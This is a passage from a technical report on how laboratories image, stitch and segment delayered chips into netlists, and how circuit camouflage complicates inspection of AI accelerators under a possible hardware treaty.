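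Between shots, the stage moves the sample to the next position. These moves take a negligible share of the time with one beam, which spends a long time on each picture, but a larger share with a multi-beam microscope, which finishes a picture in a second or two. Eberle and Zeidler, who work for the manufacturer, Carl Zeiss, report that a 61-beam instrument reached at most one trillion pixels per hour in practice, less than a quarter of the theoretical rate.

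ZEISS says its current model has 91 beams, each of which can spend as little as 12.5 nanoseconds on a pixel. Those figures imply about 26 terabytes per hour, but the company advertises just over 3. ZEISS also says that imaging one square centimetre at 3.5 nm per pixel takes about three hours, so an 800 mm² accelerator die would take about a day per layer. In a single 1.5-second shot, the company imaged a hexagon 132 µm wide on one of TechInsights' delayered chips. The accelerator die would need about 71,000 such shots, or 30 hours of scanning, not counting stage movements.

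### Where many beams are not enough

A multi-beam SEM is faster than a single-beam instrument but captures less detail. *Large Volume Electron Microscopy and Neural Microcircuit Analysis*, written for brain researchers, gives the multi-beam pixel size as 4 nm, compared with 0.7 to 1 nm for a good single-beam instrument. The multi-beam SEM collects only secondary electrons, so the analyst cannot switch to backscattered electrons for a metal layer. The paper also describes lower contrast and visible contamination, probably from a thin film of carbon that builds up on the sample.

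At 4 nm per pixel, a feature must be about 20 nm wide to span five pixels. The Kirin 9030's lowest wires would be wide enough, but the gaps between them would span only two or three pixels. A ZEISS instrument could show individual vias on the RAVEN programme's 10 nm chip, though features of that size were already difficult for it. It probably could not resolve the lowest layers of accelerators made on newer processes.

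Nickell and Zeidler (2019), in *A 331-Beam Scanning Electron Microscope*, photographed part of a delayered graphics processor with a prototype that recorded 1.7 billion pixels in 0.6 seconds. The prototype was faster than the 91-beam model, but with pixels 5 nm wide it was no sharper.

For the fifteen-layer die above, a laboratory could photograph the top seven layers in about three days on a 91-beam instrument. Photographing the lowest eight with a single fast beam would take more than six years. Ten single-beam microscopes would need nearly eight months, and because a die can be in only one microscope at a time, the laboratory would have to strip ten dies to the same layer and photograph a different part of each. This brings back the problem of combining pictures from dies that may not be identical.

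If gaps of about 10 nm allow 2 nm pixels throughout those eight layers, the time falls to two and a half years. A laboratory that needs only one block can finish much sooner, since imaging 1 mm² with 1 nm pixels takes about 14 hours at the same speed.

Another shortcut is to scan about a fifth of the pixels, in a scattered pattern, and let software fill in the rest, which would save up to four fifths of the time. This suits a company that expects a rival's chip to look much like other chips. It is riskier for an inspector looking for a few altered cells, because the software fills the gaps with what is likely to be there.

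Commercial laboratories still buy single-beam instruments for the finest layers. TechInsights' *New Lab Investments Bringing us to the Future of Reverse Engineering* announced that the company would buy a CHIPSCANNER in 2022 to photograph 3 nm chips. The German manufacturer, Raith, reports in *3D SEM image mosaics stitched over large areas and in 3D* that the instrument resolves details below 1 nm and takes pictures of up to 50,000 by 50,000 pixels. At 1 nm per pixel, each picture covers a square 50 µm wide, so one layer of an accelerator chip would need at least 320,000 such pictures.

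### Overlapping tiles

The microscope photographs a layer as a grid of tiles. Most stages have positioning errors much larger than the width of a wire, so software can't join the tiles accurately using only the positions the stage was told to move to. The operator therefore makes neighbouring tiles overlap, and the software aligns them by matching features that appear in both.

The number of tiles a layer needs depends on their size. Zhang, van der Wal and colleagues at SRI International, an American research institute, worked with Varioscale and RAVEN funding on *Fast, Full Chip Image Stitching of Nanoscale Integrated Circuits*. They give a figure of one million tiles for 1 cm² at 4 nm per pixel, using a multi-beam microscope whose tiles have about six million pixels each. James's tiles measure 16,384 pixels on a side, so the same area would take only about 23,000. At 1 nm per pixel, one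 layer of an 800 mm² die would still need about three million of these larger tiles.

James says each seam has to be accurate to within one or two pixels, and an error of more than 3 nm can join a wire to the wrong wire in the next image. A wider overlap gives the software more to compare but requires scanning more of the die twice. A 500-pixel overlap between James's tiles adds about 6% to the pixel count, while a 60-pixel overlap adds less than 1%. Zhang and colleagues needed to keep their overlap small to limit capture time. Distortion, stage drift and calibration errors then left some seams with too few matching points, so they enlarged the strip that the software searched along those seams.

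The software can find the offset between two tiles by sliding one strip over the other and measuring how well they agree at each position. Zhang and colleagues instead match distinctive points:

1. Software raises the contrast in the overlap. This also brings out faint marks from polishing, which are useless to someone reading the circuit but make good landmarks, since they do not repeat.
2. It divides the overlap into small squares and picks points from each. Choosing the strongest points in the whole strip would favour a single speck of dust or one repeated pattern.
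3. It describes the surroundings of each point and pairs it with the most similar point in the other tile. It keeps a pair only if the match also holds in the opposite direction.
4. It discards pairs that imply an impossible movement, and calculates the shift, rotation and change of scale from the rest.

### Why parallel wires mislead the software

The lowest metal layers consist mostly of straight, parallel wires at a fixed pitch, so a strip of them looks the same if it slides along its length or sideways by a whole number of pitches. With a pitch of 36 nm, the software finds equally good alignments every 36 nm, and choosing the wrong one connects every wire on one side of the seam to the wrong wire on the other.

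Zhang and colleagues call this the picket-fence problem and report that it caused many of their bad alignments. The software starts from the position given by the stage and tends to settle on the nearest match. If the stage is accurate to better than half a pitch, 18 nm in this example, the nearest match is the right one. This is one reason to pay for a stage that measures its position with a laser, like the CHIPSCANNER's. James describes the same problem with capacitors built from rows of metal fingers, and with metal fill, the dummy pieces that fabs add to keep a layer's density even.

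Wire ends, vias and bends break up the pattern. A tile usually contains some of them, but the narrow strip it shares with one neighbour may not. TechInsights therefore compares more than one edge of each tile. A false match on the right edge will probably disagree with the match on the top edge.

### Adjusting all the tiles together

The order in which software joins the tiles affects the result, because an error in placing one tile carries over to the tiles placed after it. Electron images are especially prone to this, as Burian (2022) explains in *Automated Stitching for Scanning Electron Microscopy Images of Integrated Circuits*, a thesis at the Vienna University of Technology. Electric charge collects on the sample and distorts each tile by a different amount, so the measured offsets never agree perfectly. His test sets, each a complete chip layer, contained over 400 tiles, far fewer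 than an accelerator layer would need.

The usual remedy is to calculate all the positions at once. Most tiles have four neighbours and each seam belongs to two tiles, so there are about twice as many measured offsets as tiles to place. Zhang and colleagues choose the positions that make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ *w*ᵢⱼ |*R*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ − *t*ᵢⱼ|² + β Σ |*x*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ|²

The first part covers every pair of overlapping tiles. *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ are the positions of the two tiles, and *R*ᵢⱼ and *t*ᵢⱼ are the rotation and shift that the software measured between them. The difference is zero if the final positions agree exactly with the measurement. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is the number of matched points in a seam, so seams with more matches have more influence. The second part keeps tiles close to known reference positions *s*ᵢ, and β sets how strongly. Without this part, the mosaic could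 gradually drift or bend even if every seam looked good.

Squaring the errors works well when they are small and random, but badly when one measurement is wrong. For four tiles arranged in a square, the offsets measured around the square should add up to zero. If one seam has slipped by a pitch, they add up to 36 nm, and with equal weights the calculation assigns 9 nm of the error to each seam, leaving all four well beyond the 3 nm limit. If the three correct seams had ten times as many matched points as the false one, they would each move by less than 3 nm. But a repeated pattern can give a false seam plenty of matched points, so weighting does not reliably prevent the problem.

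Finding the false match and leaving it out is safer, and the three remaining offsets are enough to place the four tiles correctly. TechInsights solves the whole system, sorts the seams by how much their offsets differ from the solution, and removes the worst. James says this works better than correcting them by hand. In the four-tile example the difference is the same on every seam, so sorting would not identify the false match. The method relies on each tile belonging to several such squares, and tiles at the edge of the die belong to fewer.

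A multi-beam microscope allows another check because all the small pictures in one shot keep the same positions relative to each other. Every pair of pictures along the border between two shots should therefore show the same displacement. Zhang and colleagues find the displacement that a majority of the pairs share, shift the other pairs to match it, and then refine the result. If there is no majority, the software leaves those pictures out and requests new ones.

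Milling removes the layer, so the laboratory has to finish at least a first round of stitching before milling resumes, while it can still take new pictures. SRI put its processors in a cabinet beside the microscope and handled the images as they arrived.

### Computing time

TechInsights' timings show how quickly the matching step grows. James gives them for tiles of 16,384 by 16,384 pixels.

| Mosaic | Four-thread CPU | GPU | Cloud service |
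|---|---|---|---|
| 240 tiles, 60-pixel overlap | 15 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 567 tiles, 500-pixel overlap | 33 hours | About 3 hours | 17 minutes |

The second mosaic has just over twice as many tiles as the first, but the CPU took over 130 times as long. Most of the increase probably comes from the wider overlap, which gives the software more pixels to compare and more positions to try. The cloud service is fast because each seam is a separate calculation, so TechInsights could process up to 3,000 at a time, each in its own small program on Amazon's servers.

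At 1 nm per pixel, the 567 tiles cover 0.14 mm², so an 800 mm² die would need about 5,600 such mosaics per layer. Processing them one after another would take about two months in the cloud, nearly two years on the GPU and 21 years on the CPU. These estimates use timings from 2021, and a laboratory could process several mosaics in parallel, so computing need not take longer than photographing the layer. A more accurate stage would also help by allowing narrower overlaps between tiles.

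Zhang and colleagues save time by working in stages, first within each multi-beam shot, then across regions of hundreds or thousands of shots. They index the pictures by position, so the software can find a tile's neighbours without searching the whole collection. They also experimented with using the chip's repeating patterns to line up pictures. Circuit designers place standard cells on a regular grid, and a mathematical analysis of a large region reveals the grid's spacing and direction. This method cannot tell one repeat from another, so it complements the matching of individual features.

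### Stacking the layers

After joining the tiles of each layer, analysts stack the pictures of the layers. Each via must line up with the wires above and below it, or the reconstructed circuit will be wrong. Karadağ and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to choose anchor points that appear in two neighbouring layers and stretch one picture until the points coincide. Vias make good anchors because their positions are visible in both layers.

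The stretching is necessary because the die leaves the microscope after every layer and comes back at a slightly different angle and temperature. Silicon expands by about 2.6 parts per million for each degree Celsius, so one degree changes the width of a 26 mm die by nearly 70 nm, about two wire pitches. A few anchors can easily correct a uniform expansion, but distortion from charging varies from place to place and needs many more.

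Raith, the manufacturer, says that its laser-guided stage makes the pictures easier to join because the software has the absolute position of every pixel across the die. The stage cannot correct for changes in the die, however. Some researchers have used machine learning to align layers, but Karadağ and colleagues found none who had used it to join tiles.

An error of half a pitch is easy to notice because vias end up between wires. A shift of exactly one pitch is harder to notice because nearly every via still lands on a wire, but the wrong one. The mistake shows at the ends of wires, where some vias connect to nothing, and where the pattern changes. A laboratory can check these places on every pair of neighbouring layers, but only if its images show where each wire stops.

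## Turning images into a circuit

Once the layers line up, software converts the greyscale images into a netlist, which is a list of components and the connections between them. It first outlines the wires and vias on each metal layer and the gates beneath them, a step known as segmentation. It then identifies the standard cells that the transistors form and traces the wires between them to produce the netlist. Analysts can group the cells into larger blocks afterwards. An early mistake carries through the later steps, so a speck of dust over one via can cause a missing connection in the netlist.

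### Finding wires and vias

Analysts once traced circuits by crawling over printed photographs, according to Karadağ and colleagues. The simplest automatic method labels every pixel above a chosen brightness as metal. Vias often show up as even brighter dots on the wires.

A fixed cut-off fails when the wires vary in brightness, as they did on the 10 nm chip that DiBattista and colleagues delayered. Other programs look for edges, where brightness changes steeply, or use what the laboratory knows about the manufacturing process. A wire narrower than the process allows, or a via of the wrong size, is probably a mistake.

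Most recent work uses machine learning. People mark the wires by hand on some of the images, then train a neural network to mark them on the rest. *SAMSEM* (Gehrmann, Ricker et al., 2026) adapted a general-purpose model from Meta that outlines objects in ordinary photographs. Without extra training, the model made about 76 errors per 100 wires. Training it on images of seven chips reduced the rate to 0.72 errors per 100 wires on other images of the same chips.

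Much of the difficulty came from image size. An SEM image is often 10,000 pixels or more on a side, but Meta's model works on images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Shrinking the image merged neighbouring wires. Cutting it into tiles of 512 pixels kept the wires separate, but the model marked wires that did not exist on tiles that contained only glass or only metal. Gehrmann and colleagues therefore run the model on both the shrunken and the tiled versions and choose between the results tile by tile, mainly by counting tiny specks, which indicate a bad result. If both results are full of specks, the program refers the tile to a person.

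The method is slow for a large die. One tile took 0.92 seconds on an Nvidia H100 GPU. At 1 nm per pixel, one layer of an 800 mm² die has about three billion tiles, which would take one H100 nearly 90 years, or a thousand of them about a month. A simpler setting took 0.4 seconds per tile, which would still need two weeks on a thousand H100s. A laboratory would probably want a program that needs less computation for most of the die.

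### Wrong pixels and wrong connections

The share of pixels that such software labels correctly is a poor measure of whether it has recovered the right circuit. Suppose a 5-pixel gap separates two wires in an image of 16,384 by 16,384 pixels, and the software draws a bridge one pixel wide across it. Only five of the 268 million pixels are wrong, but the netlist now joins two separate signals. If the software instead draws every wire one pixel too wide, and the wires and gaps are each 20 pixels across, 2.5% of the pixels are wrong but every connection is still correct.

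Trindade, Ukwatta and colleagues (2018), in *Segmentation of Integrated Circuit Layouts from Scan Electron Microscopy Images*, introduced a measure that counts four kinds of electrically significant differences: a break in a wire, a short between two wires, a nonexistent wire that the software reported, and a real wire that it missed.

The two versions of Meta's model had similar pixel accuracy but very different numbers of electrical errors. The version that shrank the whole image labelled 95.0% of pixels correctly and made 1,914 electrical errors on 36,413 wires. The version that used tiles labelled 95.4% of pixels correctly and made 286 electrical errors on the same wires.

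Software can also be trained to avoid electrical errors directly. Gehrmann and colleagues added a training penalty for merging or splitting wires, which reduced shorts from 211 to 146 on the chips used in training. On unfamiliar chips, the penalty also reduced shorts but increased breaks from 351 to 531, resulting in slightly more errors in total than without it.

### Unfamiliar chips

Programs that do well on one chip often do badly on another. Gehrmann and colleagues trained several programs on the same seven chips, then tested them on seven others.

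| Program | Errors per 100 wires, chips used in training | Errors per 100 wires, other chips |
|---|---|---|
| SAMSEM | 0.72 | 5.53 |
| SAMIC, an earlier adaptation of a Meta model | 5.98 | 27.16 |
| DeepLabV3, a standard neural network | 6.01 | 24.77 |
| FCN, an older neural network | 5.68 | 38.38 |

A network learns what wires look like from its training images, but their appearance varies with the fab's metals and wire shapes, the delayering method, and the microscope settings. In one set of test images, the vias produced dark halos over the wires beneath them. None of the training images had halos, so the network misclassified the dark areas as glass and left gaps in the wires there.

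Unfamiliarity explains only part of the drop. The second group of chips had poorer images, including some in which delayering had removed wires and left only their outlines. People also had to mark the correct answers by hand, and in a few places they couldn't tell whether two wires touched.

Training on more chips helped, and the improvement had not levelled off at seven. The final version was trained on all fourteen chips, so it could not be tested on an unfamiliar one. It made 0.62 errors per 100 wires on images held out of training. The fourteen chips were made on processes from about 200 to 20 nm, all older than those used for current accelerators. More training images are hard to get because laboratories rarely publish them, often for legal reasons. Gehrmann and colleagues could not release images of thirteen of their fourteen chips.

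This might be less of a problem for a treaty laboratory than for a university, since the laboratory would examine the same few accelerator models repeatedly. Its staff could hand-label several hundred images from the first sample of each model and train the software on them. Images of later samples would resemble the training images, as long as the laboratory kept its preparation and microscope settings the same.

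### Recognising standard cells

The transistor layers need a different approach, because the aim is to identify logic gates. The older method is template matching, in which software compares a reference image of each standard cell with every position along the rows of the die and records the close matches. Cells can appear mirrored, so the software has to try those versions too.

A laboratory studying someone else's chip usually doesn't have the designer's cell library, which would supply the reference pictures. *Hardware Reverse Engineering* describes the usual solution: an analyst works out each type of cell by hand once, and software then finds all the copies. Programs can also build the library by searching for recurring patterns, though someone still has to determine what each pattern does.

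Software can instead find individual transistors, which lie wherever a gate crosses a strip of active silicon, and then trace the short wires inside the cell. In the NAND cell described earlier, two of the four transistors are in series between the output and ground, and the other two are in parallel between the output and the power supply. In a NOR cell, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 0, the two transistors on the ground side are in parallel and the two on the power supply side are in series.

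An analyst therefore has to know each transistor's type, or which rail is power and which is ground, to tell the two cells apart. On the 10 nm chip, the electron scan provided the transistor types. The lost fins did not matter, because their number affects a gate's speed and strength but not its logic.

Lecture slides from Asadi show how software can turn this into a lookup. The software computes a descriptor, a code for the way a cell's transistors connect, and searches a database of known gates for the same code. The lookup works on cells with unfamiliar shapes because two layouts of the same gate can share one descriptor. An analyst examines any arrangement that isn't in the database.

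If a process makes it impossible to recognise whole cells, *CRESS* says analysts have to recover every transistor and then divide the resulting network into gates. Reed (2019), in *Reverse Engineering*, explains that a transistor netlist is correct but hard to use, so engineers need one made of gates and flip-flops, with any memories and analogue circuits as separate blocks. Template matching of whole cells is quicker but easier to fool, because a designer can make one cell look like another.

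### From wires to a netlist

After segmentation, each wire is an outline with known coordinates. Software numbers every outline and checks each via. If a via touches wire 12 on one layer and wire 80 on the next, the two belong to the same net, a set of metal pieces that all carry one signal. The software repeats this through the whole stack until each net links the output of one cell to the inputs of others.

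The netlist records the result. This one describes four NAND gates:

| Gate | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | A, B | N1 |
| G2 | A, N1 | N2 |
| G3 | B, N1 | N3 |
| G4 | N2, N3 | Y |

Together the gates compute an exclusive OR (XOR), whose output Y is 1 when A and B differ. If a one-pitch misalignment between two layers makes the software connect G3 to A instead of B, Y is 1 only when A is 1 and B is 0. This incorrect circuit still gives the right output for three of the four possible inputs, and nothing in the table looks odd.

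XOR gates matter on an AI processor because adders contain many of them, and some programs find adders by searching for XOR patterns. An inspector counting arithmetic units from a netlist with this mistake might miss one.

### One error in a million

Counting transistors, vias and wires together, 10¹¹ is a reasonable round number for the features on a large accelerator die. If software misread only one feature in a million, the result would still contain

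10¹¹ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁵ errors,

or 100,000. On an 800 mm² die, that is 125 in every square millimetre. An analyst who needed two minutes to correct each would take about 3,300 hours, or two working years, and would have to find them first.

Published error rates are far higher. If one feature in ten is a wire, the die has 10¹⁰ wires. Even at the 0.62 errors per 100 wires that Gehrmann and colleagues reported for their final version, the software would make 62 million errors on the wires alone. Correcting them at the same speed would take about 1,200 working years.

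Karadağ and colleagues suggest that some errors may take less work to correct in the netlist than in the images. Simple checks can locate some of the errors by flagging any input that connects to nothing and any net joined to two outputs. But the mistake in the XOR circuit would pass both checks, because every input has a source and every net has one driver.

Software would compare the recovered circuit with a trusted reference, which Botero, Wilson and colleagues call golden data in *Hardware Trust and Assurance through Reverse Engineering*. In a treaty inspection, this would be the declared layout or an agreed reference chip. The software would list every difference, and analysts would return to the images at each one.

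At one error per million features, the main problem with this comparison is false alarms. A hidden circuit with 100 features has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a misread feature, so it would almost certainly appear in the list of differences. But analysts would have to find it among 100,000 entries.

AI processors allow another check because they repeat the same blocks many times. If the designer used one layout for every copy, software could compare the copies and find a wire that is broken in one but intact in hundreds of others. The images would show whether the software had misread the wire or someone had altered the chip. The comparison would not reveal a change made to every copy.

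Errors are much less of a problem in a small block. At one error per million features, a block of 10,000 features has a 99% chance of containing no errors, but a block of a million features has only a 37% chance.

### Grouping gates into blocks

A finished netlist can contain billions of gates with no names and no indication of which belong together. The designer's software discards that information when it produces the layout, so analysts have to reconstruct it from the connections.

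Gates in the same block usually have more connections with each other than with the rest of the chip, so software can look for blocks by finding dense clusters of connections. It can also use position, since designers place related cells close together to keep the wires short. Karadağ and colleagues describe finer clues for identifying registers, which are groups of flip-flops that hold the bits of one number. Each bit normally goes through the same calculation, so the circuits feeding the flip-flops look alike, and the flip-flops often share a control signal.

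The flip-flops that control a block's sequence of steps tend to have input logic unlike their neighbours', and their outputs often loop back to their own inputs because the next step depends on the current one.

Software then compares each cluster with a library of known blocks, such as adders and multipliers. For a promising match, it can try to prove that the cluster and the known block give the same output for every possible input. A proof is very strong evidence of a match, but one wrong connection in the recovered circuit can prevent it.

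Almost all of these programs assume an error-free netlist, according to Karadağ and colleagues, and some have been tested only on circuits made of arithmetic blocks. Experts must still work out by hand what the whole circuit is for. An inspector could therefore hope for software that counts multipliers, but not software that recognises a hidden function nobody has described.

### The 2026 review

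The best overview of public research is Karadağ and colleagues' survey. They screened 973 papers, found through database searches and citations, and kept 187. Of these, 87 are about chips, 77 are about analysing netlists, and 23 are about field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose owners can rewire them after purchase. The last round of citation searching, in December 2025, added only one paper, so the survey probably missed little within its scope.

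The count of four papers on FinFET chips and none on gate-all-around chips may be slightly low, because another 39 papers on chips do not disclose the process. The survey also leaves out technical reports, dissertations and papers in languages other than English. Even so, it suggests that universities have published little on the kind of chip a treaty on AI hardware would cover.

Karadağ and colleagues also tried to reuse the software, images and data that accompanied the papers. They found 30 such artifacts, five of which were no longer accessible. Two research assistants worked on the artifacts without contacting their creators, and spent at least six hours on one before giving up on it. All 20 available tools ran, though only six ran without trouble. The assistants could test the results of 18 papers and reproduced the key results of seven.

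The other eleven may still be correct, since most attempts failed because the images, labelled data or scoring programs were missing. But a laboratory adopting these methods would have to validate them itself, and many were never tested on more than one chip.

Karadağ and colleagues consider fully automatic recognition unrealistic and expect people to keep correcting the output of segmentation software by hand. They suggest programs that give confidence estimates with their results, so analysts can concentrate on the doubtful places.

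They also point out that a government agency has to trust a contractor's results when the tools and data are proprietary, because it cannot check them independently. Two governments that distrust each other would find this much harder to accept. The two governments could test a laboratory's software on a chip whose complete layout they both hold, and agree on an error rate before any disputed sample arrives. Export rules might get in the way, since the European Union could classify tools for extracting circuits as dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses.

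### Commercial claims

Companies claim to be well ahead of the published research. TechInsights' *Reverse Engineering Subscriptions*, a sales page, advertises "circuit extraction down to 3nm". It does not say whether the company has extracted whole chips or only selected circuits. Extracting selected circuits would suit many of the company's customers, because a patent dispute usually concerns one small part of a chip.

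TechInsights has worked on larger extractions for years. Pawlowicz (2016), who also helped introduce the electrical error count, gave a conference talk for the company titled *Large Scale Integrated Circuit Schematic Reconstruction Below 14 nm*. TechInsights later funded the research for *A Data-Driven Approach for Automated Integrated Circuit Segmentation* (Yu, Trindade and colleagues, 2022), which based its tests on the needs of industry. This work is good reason to believe that the company can extract circuits from advanced chips, but it doesn't establish how much of a chip the company can cover or how many errors remain.

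*Large-Area Automated Layout Extraction Methodology for Full-IC Reverse Engineering* (Quijada, Dura and colleagues, 2018) describes a process intended for whole chips, from delayering to a layout file ready for netlist extraction. The RAVEN programme's 10 nm work came closer to a modern processor, but its published images cover only part of the wiring.

No full netlist from a leading-edge processor seems to be public. A company or intelligence agency could secretly have one, and imaging would not take prohibitively long for an organisation with dozens of microscopes. But that organisation would also need spare dies, enormous computing capacity and a way to correct a very large number of errors. An agreement that required a complete netlist of every sampled accelerator would therefore depend on a capability that nobody has publicly demonstrated.

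## Disguised cells and dummy structures

Some designers deliberately make their chips hard to reconstruct, mainly to stop rivals from copying their work. Even perfect pictures of every layer can then yield the wrong netlist. Rambus' *Circuit Camouflage Technology*, a sales page from a company that licenses security designs to chipmakers, lists competitors and state actors among the threats. Rambus usually creates its disguised cells for a single customer or chip, so an analyst who works out the cells in one product learns little about those in the next.

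Digital TV News' *Inside Secure acquires SypherMedia* lists pay TV and printer ink cartridges as established markets for circuit camouflage. Design & Reuse's *Circuit Camouflage Technology*, an undated catalogue entry, offers it on processes down to 28 nm, with a 14 nm version in development. Rambus now says it works on any process. None of the three sources mentions AI accelerators, but an accelerator designer could have the same reason to use it.

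The table lists the main kinds of disguise from the inspector's side.

| Disguise | Effect on an ordinary SEM image | What can expose it | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with a false appearance | Software records the wrong logic function | Electrical tests, or the two methods below | Grows with the number of suspect cells |
| Changed doping | Usually none | Voltage contrast, other doping-sensitive imaging | One more layer, with up to 16 times as many images |
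| Contacts that do not connect | They look like working contacts | TEM cross-section, electrical probing | One slice crosses about 80 gates |
| Filler and dummy wires | Extra shapes and connections | Tracing through the layers, comparison with the declared layout | Mostly computing |
| Layout that imitates another block | Software names the wrong block | Close study of the block's cells, tests on a working chip | Depends on the size of the block |

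### Cells that look alike

NYU Abu Dhabi's *Design-for-Trust Techniques* gives the example of a cell that may be a NAND, NOR or XOR gate but looks the same from above in each case. Twenty such cells would leave an analyst with 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible circuits.

The analyst can rule out most of these circuits by feeding chosen inputs into a working copy of the chip and discarding any circuit that would have given a different output. *Proof of Reverse Engineering Barrier* (Farheen, Botero and colleagues, 2021) reports that software can identify the cells this way in minutes. But the method works well only if the analyst knows which cells are ambiguous and there are not too many of them.

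Farheen and colleagues at the University of Florida had earlier proposed covert gates to remove that advantage. A covert gate looks like an ordinary cell, but at least one of its inputs does nothing. An apparent NAND gate might invert one signal and ignore the other. Since any cell could be a covert gate, the analyst has to suspect all of them. In the group's earlier work, one standard kind of test failed to identify 98% of the covert gates. *Scalable IP Mimicry* (2025) ranks them as the best current camouflage because nobody has reported reverse engineering them. That is weak evidence of their strength, since a government laboratory that succeeded would be unlikely to publish.

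Some ambiguity arises even without camouflage. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy et al., 2026) found that ordinary cell libraries can contain cells that have different functions but look the same in the usual SEM images.

### Differences in doping

Fabs add small amounts of other elements to silicon to control how it conducts, a step called doping. Changing the doping can leave a transistor permanently on or off without altering its shape. Even heavily doped silicon has only about one foreign atom for every 200 silicon atoms, so the change is almost invisible in an ordinary SEM image.

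Voltage contrast can reveal the difference because the doping determines how large a conducting region each contact joins. At a suitable beam voltage, more electrons leave the sample than arrive, so the surface becomes positively charged. A contact that joins a large region draws replacement electrons from it and looks bright, while one that joins a small region stays charged, pulls its secondary electrons back and looks dark.

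In *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014), Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues tested whether imaging could reveal differences in doping on a purpose-built 180 nm chip. The chip held ten copies each of ten versions of a circuit that differed only in doping. They polished it down to the contacts and imaged it with an optical microscope, an SEM and a FIB. The optical microscope showed nothing useful. The SEM distinguished all four combinations of doping that occur in such transistors, and the FIB distinguished enough of them to read the circuit.

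This method requires exposing and photographing an extra layer. Telling all four combinations apart also took four times the magnification, and therefore up to 16 times as many images. Sugawara and colleagues estimate that 77 images at the lower magnification would cover an encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates, or about 194 gates per image. At the higher magnification, each image would cover only about 12 gates, so a die with a billion gates would need around 80 million images if the ratio held on newer processes.

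Nobody seems to have published the same test on FinFETs. DiBattista and colleagues scanned the 10 nm chip from the back and could tell the two types of transistor apart, but that kind of scan may not reveal a change to a single transistor.

Voltage contrast also needs clean surfaces. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026), a conference abstract, notes that gas molecules settle on a sample as it moves through air from the ion mill to the microscope, and describes a machine that combines the two instruments.

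Other instruments measure the doping more directly but cover less area. A blog post, *Paper on pixel reverse engineering technique* (2025), reproduces the abstract of a study that combined two of them to map a pixel. In the first, an ion beam knocked atoms off the surface and a mass spectrometer identified them. This mapped large areas at a resolution better than 20 nm, which is enough to separate neighbouring gates on a 5 nm chip but not to see inside a fin. Atom probe tomography then took a tiny specimen apart atom by atom to measure the amounts. An inspector could use the first method on a suspicious block and the second on a single transistor.

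### Contacts that do not connect

A designer can also leave a contact electrically disconnected even though it looks complete from above. *Obfuscating the Interconnects* (2020) suggests that voltage contrast might expose these dummy contacts, because they should charge differently from real ones, but adds that nobody had yet demonstrated it.

Farheen and colleagues tested the idea a year later. They made three kinds of real contact and two kinds of dummy, and imaged them at 1 to 25 kV with both secondary and backscattered electrons, for 3 to 320 µs per pixel. At 1 kV the brightness mostly reflected residue from cleaning, and at 25 kV the sample charged so quickly that the images were poor. At 15 kV the brightness of the two dummies overlapped heavily with that of two of the real contacts. Only the real contact attached to very little metal stood out, so an analyst who flagged dark contacts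 as dummies would have flagged real ones. Pattern-recognition software did not separate real contacts from dummies either.

This result is discouraging for an inspector, but it comes from the inventors of covert gates, who used test structures with gold contacts. A commercial chip might behave differently.

A TEM cross-section through the contact should show the break, but the analyst has to know where to cut, since the widest slice from the Kirin 9030 crossed only about 80 gates. The laboratory can also put fine needles on a transistor's contacts and measure whether current flows, though the electron beam used to guide the needles can change a delicate transistor. Both methods suit an analyst who already suspects a particular cell.

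Voltage contrast has worked on a different structure, the antifuse, which an inspector might care about more. Antifuses are tiny insulators that the factory breaks down electrically to record a 1, and many chips use them to store serial numbers, encryption keys and factory settings. The bits all look the same in an SEM (Zonenberg 2025, slides). Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues (2025), in *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses*, read the bits on a 40 nm chip using voltage contrast in a FIB. Manufacturers had long claimed that this kind of memory was highly secure. If the method works on newer chips, a treaty laboratory could check a die's serial number against the declared one. It might also learn which blocks the factory had disabled, if the designer recorded that in antifuses.

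### Filler and dummy wires

Most nonfunctional shapes on a chip are not meant to deceive. Layout software puts filler cells into gaps between working cells, and fabs add metal fill. Tracing usually reveals the metal fill because it connects to nothing. Dummy wires connected to the circuit are more of a nuisance. *Physical Design Obfuscation of Hardware* (2019) reports that companies widely use these wires and irregular layouts, but that an analyst can still recover the whole netlist and only needs more time to understand it.

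Filler matters most because something could be hidden in it. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested whether SEM images would reveal logic cells where the declared layout shows filler, or one kind of cell in place of another. They could not alter finished chips, so one team changed ten cells in the layout file of each of four chips. The other team, without knowing where the changes were, photographed the lowest layer of each chip from the back and compared the images with the files.

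| Process | Cells | Area | Changes found | False alarms | SEM time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 2.1 mm² | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 1.8 mm² | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 1.1 mm² | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 1.0 mm² | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The software found every added cell, because filler looks darker than working cells and has no vias. The three changes it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. Dust and debris caused 161 of the 517 false alarms. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* says that at 28 nm a speck or hair can cover a whole row of cells, and suggests working in a clean room with a microscope designed for chips.

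Colleagues made these substitutions at random, and a state that wanted to hide a circuit would choose its cells more carefully. Even so, comparing a chip with its declared layout worked far better than trying to understand an unknown chip.

Rambus sells fill that leaves no empty space on the die, so that nobody can insert a circuit without breaking something. This would protect an honest designer against a dishonest fab, but it could make inspection harder if the fill resembles working logic, because the software could no longer rely on filler being dark and empty.

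### Layouts that mislead software

The newest camouflage research targets programs that recognise blocks in a netlist. In *Disguising Topology and Side-Channel Information through Covert Gate- and ML-Enabled IP Camouflaging*, Fan, Koblah and Forte (2026) rearranged small encryption circuits so that each would look like part of a different cipher, and used covert gates to hide the mismatch. They then tested the circuits on a neural network that classifies gates by their connections.

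In the clearest case, a circuit from the PRESENT cipher imitated one from AES. The network scored 0.05 for recognising the real circuit, where 1 is perfect, and 0.95 for the false one. When the same circuit imitated DES, the network mostly missed the real function (0.10) but also scored low for the decoy (0.37). The disguises added 2 to 14% to the area and 2 to 25% to the power.
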